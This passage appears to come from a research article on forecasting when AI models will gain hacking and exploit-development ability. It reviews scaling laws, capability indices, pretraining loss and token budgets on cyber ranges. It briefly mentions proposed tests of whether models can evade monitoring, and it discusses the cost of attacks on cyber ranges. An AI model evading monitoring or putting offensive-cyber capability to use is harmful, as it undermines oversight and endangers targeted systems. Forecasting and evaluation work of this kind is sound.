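In the GSM8K experiments with Pythia, α ranged from about 0.12 with one attempt to 0.375 with 10,000 attempts, so a forecaster can't simply reuse a value from another test setup.

Krajewski's team also tried the two-stage method on their own models. Its forecasts were off by 4.4 to 4.7 points on average, while the direct law's were off by 1.5 in the same comparison. The team attributes the difference to errors in the loss forecast that grow in the second stage.

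### Do the two results conflict?

The two papers disagree less than they appear to. Lourie, Hu and Cho counted S-shaped curves as irregular, while the Apple researchers fitted an S-shaped curve, which might also fit some of the tasks that Lourie, Hu and Cho counted as irregular. The Apple team also kept its training method and data mixture fixed, and it used 12 popular benchmarks covering general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that none of the 46 tasks in the earlier collection tested open-ended generation.

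Data can matter as much as compute. When Krajewski and colleagues trained models on C4 alone, scores on eight general tests still followed the law, but scores on mathematics and code stayed at chance level. More compute didn't help because C4 contained too little of either subject. A law for hacking scores would presumably also hold only for a particular data mixture.

The main limitation for forecasting dangerous abilities is that the fit uses only runs that score at least five points above chance. With α at 0.3, a model that scores 10% would have scored 5% with about two-fifths of the compute, 1% with a tenth of it and 0.01% with a hundredth. The forecaster would therefore have almost no usable results from much smaller models.

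So the law can help predict how fast a score will rise after it starts rising, but not when that will happen. The Apple researchers say extrapolation becomes reliable only above a level of compute that differs from task to task. Their work weakens the claim that benchmark scores are generally unpredictable, but a string of zeros on a hacking test still provides almost no information.

### Identical training, different outcomes

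All these curves model the score as a function of compute plus a little noise. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* by training the same model many times with different random seeds. A seed sets the model's starting weights and the order in which it sees its data.

In one experiment, researchers trained 200 small models of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models split into those that could add the longer numbers and those that mostly couldn't. As size increased, the share of successful models rose fairly gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. A researcher who trained one model per size could see either a sudden jump or steady progress, depending on the random seeds.

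The average score doesn't show this split. If 30% of runs scored 80% and the rest scored zero, the average would be 24%, a score no model got.

The researchers then checked whether all-or-nothing scoring had caused the split. They replaced it with the loss on the worst token in each answer, a measure with no cutoff, and still found two groups. For a more realistic test, they took a half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 language model, randomly reset parts of its final layers and retrained 80 copies on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. When MMLU made up 10% of the data, some copies scored near zero and others scored 25% or more. A larger model, with 1.5 billion parameters, consistently reached about 25% or better on the same mixture. But guessing would also score 25%, so the split mostly shows which models had learned to answer in the right format and is weaker evidence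 about knowledge or reasoning.

In June 2026 a follow-up study, *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues), looked for the cause inside models. It used ten models with different random seeds at each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. One task was to continue a repeated sequence. Every model at the two largest sizes learned to do this, but some of the smaller ones never did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average. Within a given model, the probability of the right answer stayed very low and then rose sharply between one saved checkpoint and the next.

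The jump coincided with a change in attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. The relevant parts of the model went from spreading their attention almost evenly just before the jump to focusing on the tokens needed to copy the sequence just after it. When the researchers inserted up to 16 of the new attention patterns into the checkpoint from before the jump, they recovered most of the improvement. This is good evidence that the earlier attention patterns had been limiting the model's performance.

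These experiments suggest that jumps are not always artefacts of scoring. All-or-nothing scoring can produce a jump, but a single model can also jump on a measure that has no cutoff. The probability that a training run will produce the skill changes gradually, but a developer who trains one very expensive model sees only one outcome, so a forecast near a jump should be a probability. Small trial runs may not give warning either. If each has a 10% chance of producing the skill, five runs will all fail 59% of the time.

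It isn't clear how much this matters for the largest models. The experiments used small models and narrow skills, and larger models succeeded more reliably. A benchmark that tests hundreds of skills would also average out much of the luck. The risk of surprise is greatest when a dangerous ability depends on one skill that models either have or lack.

### Predicting a jump in advance

Fine-tuning, which means giving a model extra training on the task itself, can give earlier warning of a jump in scores. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned weak models and found that they began to succeed at a lower level of general ability than models that had only seen a few examples in a prompt. The amount of fine-tuning data determined how much lower. The researchers fitted a formula to this shift and extrapolated it to the case without fine-tuning.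 This let them forecast, while ordinary models still failed at the task, when such models would begin to succeed.

This method addresses the gap that the compute laws leave. But to apply it to hacking, a developer would need many solved hacking tasks and would have to train models to hack. The forecast would also be for models that are only prompted, whereas developers now train their models extensively after pretraining.

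Work from 2026 adds better measurements before a large training run and new kinds of warning during it. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) found that poor tuning had hidden scaling laws in very small models. Tuning means choosing hyperparameters, the settings that a developer fixes before training, such as how quickly the model adjusts its weights. When the researchers tried 4 combinations of settings at each model size, they saw no law. A rough one appeared with 64 combinations, and it was accurate with 256. But the law predicts pretraining loss, not task scores, and small errors still grow as it is extended to larger models.

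Forecasts made during training can use scores from early in the run. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on the histories of 144 earlier training runs. It uses the scores from the first 20% of a new run and the model's probabilities for individual tokens to predict the remaining scores. Across 66 tasks, its average error was 1.99 points, against 3.56 for a standard S-shaped formula, even though the researchers gave the formula the true future loss. The formula's error was about four times as large on unfamiliar model families as on new random seeds of familiar ones. The network also gives a range for each forecast, and its 80% ranges contained 77.6% of results.

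Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tested whether changes inside a model can predict when it will learn a skill. Language models copy repeated sequences using a mechanism that builds on a simpler one, which attends to the previous token. Howe trained 30 tiny models that differed only in their random seeds and recorded when the simpler mechanism formed in each. That timing almost perfectly predicted the order in which the models learned to copy, typically 975 steps ahead, or about 15% of the training run. A rule based on training loss ranked the models equally well but gave only 50 steps' notice.

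Howe also built an artificial language in which the simpler mechanism was useful on its own. In that language, the warning gave false alarms in all ten models that could not learn to copy. Combining the warning with an early sign of copying in the model's output removed the false alarms. The method works only when researchers already know which internal mechanism comes first, and the single-author study covers very small models. Nobody has identified a comparable precursor for exploit development.

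### The missing experiment on hacking

No published study appears to have trained a series of models with increasing pretraining compute and tested them on hacking tasks, though developers may have done so privately. The closest public work, *Cyber-Zero* (2025), reports controlled experiments with two sizes of the open model Qwen3. These varied the number of attempts at each task, the variety of challenges used in training and the number of worked examples per challenge. Scores on three hacking benchmarks rose as the number of attempts went from one to five, but this doesn't show how a larger pretraining run would affect scores.

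Evidence also suggests that pretraining compute alone would predict scores poorly. *Feyospace-v1* (2026) compares versions of models that share a starting point but received different later training, and finds that their capture-the-flag scores depend strongly on that training. In a separate experiment, fine-tuning one open model on examples of exploit development raised its coverage of the capabilities in an exploit test from 13% to 19%, with no change in pretraining compute. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success, can add gains that a scaling law based only on pretraining compute would not capture.

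A useful experiment would therefore have to keep later training the same across models or vary it separately. It would also need several seeds at each model size and enough easy tasks for small models to score above zero. On an exploit test as hard as ExploitGym, small models would probably all score zero.

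## Released models: what compute, loss and general ability predict

Without such an experiment, forecasters have to compare the models that companies have released. The effect of compute is hard to isolate in these models, but there are hundreds of them, and the best are far stronger than anything in a controlled experiment. If general ability predicted hacking ability, forecasters could also use general benchmarks, where even weak models score above zero.

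### One factor behind most scores

A model that does well at school mathematics usually does well at programming, general knowledge and reading too. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto measured how strong this tendency is in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024). They took the scores of several dozen open models on a few standard benchmarks and used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of scores that best separated the models. That one number accounted for about 80% of the variation in scores.

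Within a family of models built by the same method, the number rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Families differed mainly in how much compute they needed to reach a given value. A forecaster in 2024 who knew a family's efficiency and the compute planned for its next model could therefore make a reasonable guess at most of that model's scores.

### How a capability index is built

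Principal component analysis works best when every model has scores on the same benchmarks. Over several years that is impractical, because old models score zero on new benchmarks and new models score nearly 100% on old ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) solves this by estimating each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together. Epoch AI uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each model one number.

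The method assumes that an S-shaped curve links ability to score:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's ability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The slope, α, is high when the tasks are all about equally hard, because the score then climbs quickly once a model is good enough. The same formula in log-odds is a straight line:

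ln(score / (1 − score)) = α(C − D)

The scale has no natural zero or unit, so someone has to choose a reference benchmark and give it a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Ho and colleagues chose WinoGrande, an old test of common sense. In the invented example below, the reference is benchmark A.

| Model | Score on A | Score on B | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 1% | 0 |
| Second | 88% | 18% | 2 |
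| Third | not tested | 82% | 4 |

The first model's 50% on A gives log-odds of 0, and the second model's 88% gives log-odds of 2. Because A is the reference, these are also the models' abilities. On benchmark B, the same two models have log-odds of −4.6 and −1.5. Two extra units of ability raised the log-odds by 3.1, so B's slope is about 1.5 and its difficulty is about 3. The third model has log-odds of 1.5 on B, which puts its ability one unit above B's difficulty, at about 4.

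The curves can now be used to estimate scores missing from the table. The third model should score about 98% on A, although nobody has tested it on that benchmark. If the next model reaches an ability of 5, it should score about 95% on B.

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible combinations. No set of abilities, difficulties and slopes fits all these real scores exactly, so they chose the set that minimized the squared errors in the predicted scores. On the resulting scale, GPT-4 had an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 had 2.65, and the leading models were gaining about 0.55 units a year.

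The index also predicted METR's time horizons, which were not used to fit it. Ho and colleagues fitted a line from ability to the logarithm of the time horizon, using about 60% of the models METR had measured, then tested it on the rest. The index explained 85% of the variation, compared with a median of 62% for 18 individual benchmarks tested the same way. Forecasts of time horizons are still sensitive to small errors in ability, because the predicted time horizon is proportional to e^(3.69C), where C is ability. Overestimating ability by 0.1 raises the predicted time horizon by about 45%.

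The estimates for current models also have a margin of error. On the public index, which uses much smaller units, Epoch AI gives Claude Fable 5 a score of 162.5, with a range from 159.3 to 165.8. At the pace Epoch AI estimates for leading models, 16.6 points a year, that margin equals a little over two months of progress in either direction.

New and very hard benchmarks are a bigger problem for forecasting hacking. When almost every score is close to zero, all the data lie on the flat part of the curve, and Ho and colleagues think their method then overestimates difficulty. A forecast based on an exploit test's first few months of scores would therefore tend to put high scores too far in the future, which is more dangerous than putting them too soon.

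### What a point on the index is worth

The best model's score on the index has risen in a nearly straight line. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nobody has shown the units to be equal steps of ability, so the line doesn't establish that AI is improving by the same amount each year. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, going from 27% to 50% counts as one unit and going from 50% to 88% counts as two. Those sizes come from the S-curve that the method assumes, and a different S-curve could fit the scores about as well while spacing the models differently.

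Lewis compares this with IQ. The gap between 85 and 100 is the same size as the gap between 130 and 145 because psychologists set up the scale that way, and they have no independent measure of intelligence to check it against.

The choice of curve alone makes only a modest difference. Lewis found that models' index scores have a correlation of about 0.97 with their rank order, so most reasonable curves would give similar results. The benchmarks are a more serious worry, because designers build them to separate the models of the day and change them as the models change. If progress slowed, but new benchmarks were only slightly harder than old ones and separated models more finely, scores on each new benchmark could keep rising as fast as before. Distinguishing this slowdown from steady progress requires assuming that the curve has the same basic shape for every benchmark. Without that assumption,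 the scores show which models are better but not by how much.

Time horizons show how much the choice of scale matters. They have grown exponentially while the index has grown roughly linearly, and Lewis regards these as the same trend plotted on different vertical axes. If time horizons were the true scale, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be larger than all earlier progress combined.

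This objection weakens claims about acceleration more than forecasts of a particular score. A forecaster who converts scores into abilities and back uses the same curve twice, so some of the error cancels, at least within the range of existing data. They also don't need equal units to notice that every model above a certain index score can write working exploits. But predicting when the next model will reach that score requires the trend line to stay straight, and nobody has a theory that explains why it should.

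### Does hacking follow general ability?

Ren, Basart and colleagues suspected that many tests presented as measures of safety simply reflected general ability. In *Safetywashing* (2024), they calculated a general score for each model and correlated it with the model's results on each safety test. One of these tests was WMDP, a multiple-choice quiz on knowledge that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or attack computer systems. Models with higher general scores, and models trained with more compute, answered more questions correctly. This suggests that dangerous knowledge grows with general ability unless developers prevent it. But answering questions correctly doesn't show that a model can carry out an attack, and the models of 2024 could do very little hacking on their own.

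A strong correlation across all models can also hide large differences between the best ones. Suppose general ability has a standard deviation of 1 unit across all models, and each model's hacking ability is its general ability plus a random offset with a standard deviation of 0.3. The correlation between the two is then 0.96. Among only the leading models, general ability might have a standard deviation of 0.2, and the same random offsets would reduce the correlation to 0.55. At a growth rate of 0.55 units a year, an offset of 0.3 means that hacking ability arrives six or seven months earlier or later than general ability would suggest, which is a long time for a developer preparing protections.

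Ho and colleagues found differences of this kind between companies. Several Claude models did better than their general ability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. This is probably because the companies trained their models for different things.

So what a company trains for matters, and Claude Mythos Preview is the most informative case for hacking. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 and restricted access because of its hacking ability. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, a news report from DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic had not trained the model on security tasks, and its hacking skills came from training in coding, reasoning and working autonomously. If so, a model can gain a dangerous ability its developer didn't intend,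 and leaving hacking exercises out of the training data doesn't rule out hacking ability.

A forecast based on general ability would still have been late. Anthropic reported in Mythos Preview's system card that the model's general gains were above the earlier trend, and attributed them to something other than AI speeding up its research. When it released Claude Opus 4.7, the company put Mythos Preview about 5.8 index points above a line fitted to eight earlier Claude models. That line rose by about 13.6 points a year, so Mythos Preview arrived roughly five months ahead of it. Opus 4.7 was only about one point above the line.

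Five months is a short time, but *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) described the model's exploit development as a step-change over earlier frontier models. The Anthropic researchers were most worried by its ability to turn flaws into the building blocks of an attack and then combine them into a complete one. If an attack has T steps and each succeeds independently with probability p, the whole attack succeeds with probability p^T, so a modest gain per step can produce such a jump when there are many steps. Coding and autonomy may also matter more for exploits than for the average benchmark in the index. The published results can't separate these explanations.

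OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also released in April 2026, is further evidence that hacking ability follows general ability. Epoch AI reports that sceptics of the Mythos announcement argue GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks. If general ability drives hacking ability, we would expect two companies with separate training methods to reach similar scores within weeks of each other, as these did. But both companies put great effort into coding, so coding ability may explain the scores instead.

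General ability is therefore a reasonable first guess at hacking ability, with an error of perhaps several months for any one model. Targeted training can widen that error, as the fine-tuning experiment in *Feyospace-v1* showed for exploit development. Researchers have also built an index from hacking benchmarks alone, which avoids assuming that hacking ability tracks general ability.

### Pretraining loss as an early measure

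Pretraining loss can be measured before later training begins, so it could in principle give an earlier warning than any benchmark score. Companies had treated it as a trade secret, but on 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the company's figures. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argued that developers should use loss to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards.

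OpenAI reports loss as log-perplexity, which *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) describes as the average negative natural logarithm of the probabilities that the model gave to the correct tokens. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics, according to *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026). These values correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token, a rise of ten percentage points from the first ChatGPT to the models of late 2026.

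*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyses the figures for METR. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out data from OpenAI's codebase. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast, though the second rate covers less than a year. METR put the acceleration at roughly 4 to 10 times, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

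Part of the pattern could come from the way OpenAI measured it. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the held-out data set is small and that the chart may not correct for a change in tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If a new tokenizer divides the same text into 10% fewer tokens, a model that predicts the text equally well will have a loss per token of 1.00 instead of 0.90, which could hide real progress. Toby Ord has raised the possibility that the acceleration is an artefact, but Mowshowitz doubts it.

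### Similar loss, different ability

Anthropic responded on 4 December with its own loss curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. But loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, which comes later. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, used OpenAI's own models to show how much this matters. 机器之心 gives the figures, with scores from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index:

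| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the index rose by 22 points, about 45% of the whole rise from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra, while loss barely changed. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points less. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) had almost identical losses but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5.

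These scores aren't comparable with those from Epoch AI's public index. Claude Fable 5, for example, scores 169.9 on Anthropic's version and 162.5 on Epoch AI's. Anthropic also tested its own models in their best internal configuration but OpenAI's in the public one. Anthropic's and OpenAI's losses aren't comparable either, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, as Faisal (2026) points out in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*.

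Loss and ability moved together more closely in Anthropic's 2026 models. Between Fable 5 in June and an unreleased model in November, loss fell from 0.250 to 0.225 and the index rose from 169.9 to 186.3. Even so, an unreleased model from August and Fable 5.2 had nearly the same loss (0.238 and 0.237) but scored 175.8 and 179.4. Loss seems to predict ability fairly well when the rest of the training method changes slowly, but poorly when a company finds a new way to train models after pretraining.

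Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* measures how much models improve in ways that loss doesn't capture, using 19 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download and which write out their reasoning before answering. A formula based on loss and release date explained 90% of the variation in their index scores. Among models with the same loss, the index still rose by 6.9 points a year, about 52% of the rate at which the best open-weight models were improving overall (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). Ivanov corrected for differences between tokenizers and got much the same result with web text as with code, which answers one criticism of OpenAI's figures. The result may not apply to the leading closed models, or if a limit on loss pushed companies to put all their effort into later training.

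Improvements in loss and ability have also sped up at different times. Epoch AI found that the best index score began rising nearly twice as fast in April 2024, around when companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. OpenAI's loss was almost flat during those years. According to 机器之心's account of METR's analysis, when OpenAI's loss began falling quickly in 2026, the index did not speed up by a similar amount.

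Reinforcement learning may also help some abilities more than others. Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures of progress and found none in the one based on WeirdML, where a model has only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that companies had not trained models for such conditions. An AI agent attacking a network usually has many attempts and tools, so hacking ability could well have gained more from reinforcement learning than WeirdML scores did.

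Loss is therefore more useful for estimating the minimum a model will be able to do than the maximum. Faisal reports that Kaplan takes a similar view. A model with a record low loss will probably be strong even after ordinary later training, but a model with an unremarkable loss may still be dangerous.

It is also hard to know which abilities a model will have at a given loss. OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. Its unreleased November model was at 0.732, so if loss keeps falling at the recent pace of 0.156 a year, a model could reach that range in two and a half to four months. This forecast of loss is fairly precise, but it doesn't show whether the new abilities will include breaking into well-defended computers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, observed that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which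 point on OpenAI's chart.

### What training compute still predicts

Compute predicts ability less directly than loss does. Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with under 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. According to 机器之心, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish added that many used far less, and that outsiders tend to overestimate how much compute the models used. Kaplan thinks better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in ability, so total training compute is now a much worse guide to what a model can do than loss is.

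Forecasts based on compute can be wrong because outsiders usually have to estimate how much compute a company used. If they estimate 10^26 operations for a model that needed 3 × 10^25, they will overestimate the compute required for its abilities by more than a factor of three. They will then expect competitors with smaller budgets to reach the same abilities later than those competitors could.

The relationship between compute and ability also keeps changing. Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, an ability that requires 10^26 operations today would require 10^25 in about 15 months. A scaling law fitted to one company's models in one year can be accurate for that company's next model, but it will go out of date quickly.

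Legal thresholds have the same weakness. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set the threshold for frontier models at 10^26 operations. The Californian law also counts compute spent on later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a company can't avoid the threshold by moving work out of pretraining. But a model whose total compute is below the threshold can still be among the most capable in the world. Kaplan thinks a developer could remain at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 operations in a single run, even with no limit on the pace of its research.

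Since June 2026, Anthropic has called for a threshold of 10^25. If efficiency keeps improving sixfold a year, that threshold will be as outdated in about 15 months as the old one is now. A lower threshold will also cover more models that pose little danger. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A company's total supply of compute may therefore be a better sign of what it will soon be able to build than the size of any one training run.

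A threshold based on loss would adjust automatically for better pretraining algorithms. But a limit set between the losses of GPT-4.5 and o3 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which is more capable. Developers could also make their loss look worse at almost no cost, since customers don't pay for low loss. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never writes the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could still be highly capable.

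Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research, and the index score after training. A company would find it harder to understate an index score, because it would have to sell a worse product or lie about its results. But it can't measure that score until the model is trained, which is too late for protections needed during training.

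## How the testing budget changes the score

The same model can score differently on a hacking test depending on its token budget (the amount of text it may read and write while attempting a task), its tools, the number of attempts it gets and whether it finds out when an answer is wrong. These settings vary widely between tests. *Capture the Flags* (2026) gave models 200,000 tokens and three chances to submit the flag in each run, while the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has allowed 100 million tokens on a cyber range. OpenAI gave its o3 model 12 attempts at each hacking task and Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 30, according to *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025). A forecast that the next model will score 60% is therefore incomplete unless it specifies these settings.

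### What larger budgets revealed

Small budgets used to lower scores only slightly. Most of the models in METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) stopped improving far below their token limits. AISI and Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, found that this was changing with the models of November 2025. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026) describes how each organisation ran part of its private test set on models from that month and earlier. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so AISI also gave the models a tool that condensed the record of their earlier work.

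All the models did better with larger budgets, but the newer ones gained more. Raising the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens let models solve an additional 8% or so of AISI's tasks. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. On the same trend, reaching 55% would take 1.25 billion tokens per attempt. AISI had enough runs to show the effect but too few to estimate the success rates precisely.

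Cyber ranges show a similar pattern. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) tested seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on "The Last Ones", the 32-step attack on a company network, and on a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Performance rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens used. Increasing the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no plateau, and required no special skill from the person running the model.

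With the budget fixed at 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed on the company network rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6. Ten times the tokens could raise that 9.8 by 59%, or almost six steps, which is about 70% of the gain from 18 months of model development. The industrial range was much harder, and the newest models averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 of its 7 steps.

McFadyen and colleagues later checked for plateaus by measuring how steeply each curve was still rising at the token limit:

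slope = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀ 2

The slope is the number of points a model would gain from ten times the tokens if each doubling kept adding the same number of points. A model that scored 58.5% with 25 million tokens and 60% with 50 million would have a slope of about 5. A slope below 1 counted as a plateau. On AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, none of the ten models had plateaued at 50 million tokens. On the 32-step range, two of the five models had plateaued by 100 million. Of those two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed to have reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos Preview was already completing most of the attack.

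Larger budgets help little on some tests. In the same study, nearly doubling the limit on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test, added only 0.3 points, and scores on a medical test barely changed either. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, as it can in hacking by running an exploit.

But even some hacking results show little benefit from a larger budget. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports an international testing exercise in which a much larger budget made almost no difference to one model's success on Cybench. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026) tested ten AI agents on ten hacking puzzles and found that those that used more tokens didn't reliably do better. This second result is weaker evidence against the AISI results, because it compares different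 models and doesn't show what each would have done with a larger budget.

### Why the gains follow the logarithm

AISI found that agents need more tokens for longer tasks, roughly in proportion to t^0.7 to t^1.0, where t is the time a skilled human would take. A task eight times as long therefore needs about four to eight times as many tokens, though individual tasks vary a lot. The pattern holds even when counting only the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each task, so wasted effort doesn't explain it.

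A benchmark might have ten tasks that need 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 million tokens and so on, up to 51.2 million. A capable model would solve each one as soon as its budget was large enough. Each doubling of the budget would add one solved task, so the score would rise in a straight line with the budget on a logarithmic axis. *EdgeBench* (2026) finds the same kind of averaging in AI agents' progress over time, where the often jagged curves for single tasks average out to a smooth one.

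The straight line must end when the model has solved all the tasks, and it may end earlier if the model can't solve the remaining tasks at any budget. In *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* (2026), Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues fitted curves to individual tasks and found that 20 runs, each cut off at 1 million tokens, were enough to tell successive generations of models apart. The full evaluation used five runs on each of 107 tasks, with a budget of 50 million tokens per run. But the researchers also found it hard to predict which new tasks the next model would solve.

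### One long attempt or many short ones

Testers can use the same number of tokens on one long attempt or divide them among several shorter ones. The models AISI tested completed the 32-step range only with at least 30 million tokens, so ten attempts of 10 million each would probably all have failed, despite a total budget of 100 million.

McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with several shorter ones on tasks other than hacking. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, splitting the budget into ten attempts raised the share of questions with at least one correct answer from 42% to 61%. On TerminalBench, where agents work at a command line much as hackers do, the share rose only from 66% to 72%, and splitting helped only when the total budget was at least 5 million tokens. Newer models generally gained less from splitting because they made better use of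 a long attempt.

Variation in task difficulty affects how quickly the gains from extra attempts shrink. If a model has a 50% chance of solving each task and its attempts are independent, it should fail all seven of seven attempts on fewer than 1% of tasks. If its chances are instead spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the average is still 50%, but the expected share of tasks it hasn't solved after k attempts is 1/(k + 1), which is 12.5% after seven. Most of the remaining failures are on tasks where it has little chance of success.

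More generally, the share of tasks still unsolved after k attempts falls as k^(−b), where b depends on how many tasks have a success rate near zero. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) proves the link between such power laws and how difficulty is distributed across tasks. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) shows that halving the number of unsolved tasks takes 2^(1/b) times as many attempts, or about ten times as many if b is 0.3. A forecaster who extrapolated from the first few attempts using a single average success rate would greatly overestimate how many more tasks the next hundred attempts would solve.

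### A fixed cap or an open budget

AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare results across models and track progress over time. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (AISI, 2026) acknowledges that this cap understates what the best models can do. Without it, though, the leading models solve so many tasks that AISI can't estimate their time horizons. GPT-5.5, for example, solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt with the cap, and all six on every attempt without it.

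A fixed token cap can also hide progress. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models improve mainly by solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably, and less consistently by using fewer tokens. If the harder tasks need more tokens, the score under a low cap misses much of the improvement. When AISI raised its cap to 50 million tokens, the estimated trend in time horizons over the past year became about 60% steeper.

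The token cap doesn't distort every comparison. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) matched open models with the closed models that performed most like them, and found the same matches at 2.5 million and 50 million tokens. A low cap can therefore be enough to estimate how far one group of models lags behind another, even if it underestimates what both can do.

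Removing the cap can make a larger testing budget look like an improvement in the models. In AISI's example, a model scores 5% with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. If testers gave an older model 2 million tokens and an equally capable newer one 50 million, the newer model could score 25 points higher. A forecaster who attributed that gap to better models would expect similar gains to continue, even though the larger budget could explain the whole difference.

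Higher spending can still reflect real progress, because larger tasks use more compute. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (2026) separates this from spending more relative to the cost of a human doing the same task. An agent that spends ten times as much on a task that takes a human ten times as long is doing more work at the same relative cost. If it spends ten times as much on the same task, the better result comes partly from the larger budget.

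Forecasts based on training compute also need a stated testing budget. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2026) estimates that matching a larger model's performance with one trained on a tenth of the compute takes about 25 times as much compute at inference. This ratio varies between tasks, and larger models have a greater advantage on long, hard ones. The institute also found performance plateaus among models from every release period, so giving a weak model more compute won't always close the gap.

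McFadyen and colleagues recommend testing every model at the same series of budgets, from small to very large, and publishing the whole curve. The low end shows what a model can do cheaply, and the high end shows what a well-funded user could achieve. Forecasters can also compare models at the same budget without mistaking extra spending for progress. This is the best answer to the dilemma, though it costs the most.

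### What an attacker can afford

Real attackers also have limited budgets, which is one defence of a low cap, but most could afford far more than the usual caps allow. With AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, the average run cost about $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60. A range attempt of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $1.19 with the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek didn't get as far into the network. At the Opus rate, 2.5 million tokens would cost about $2.

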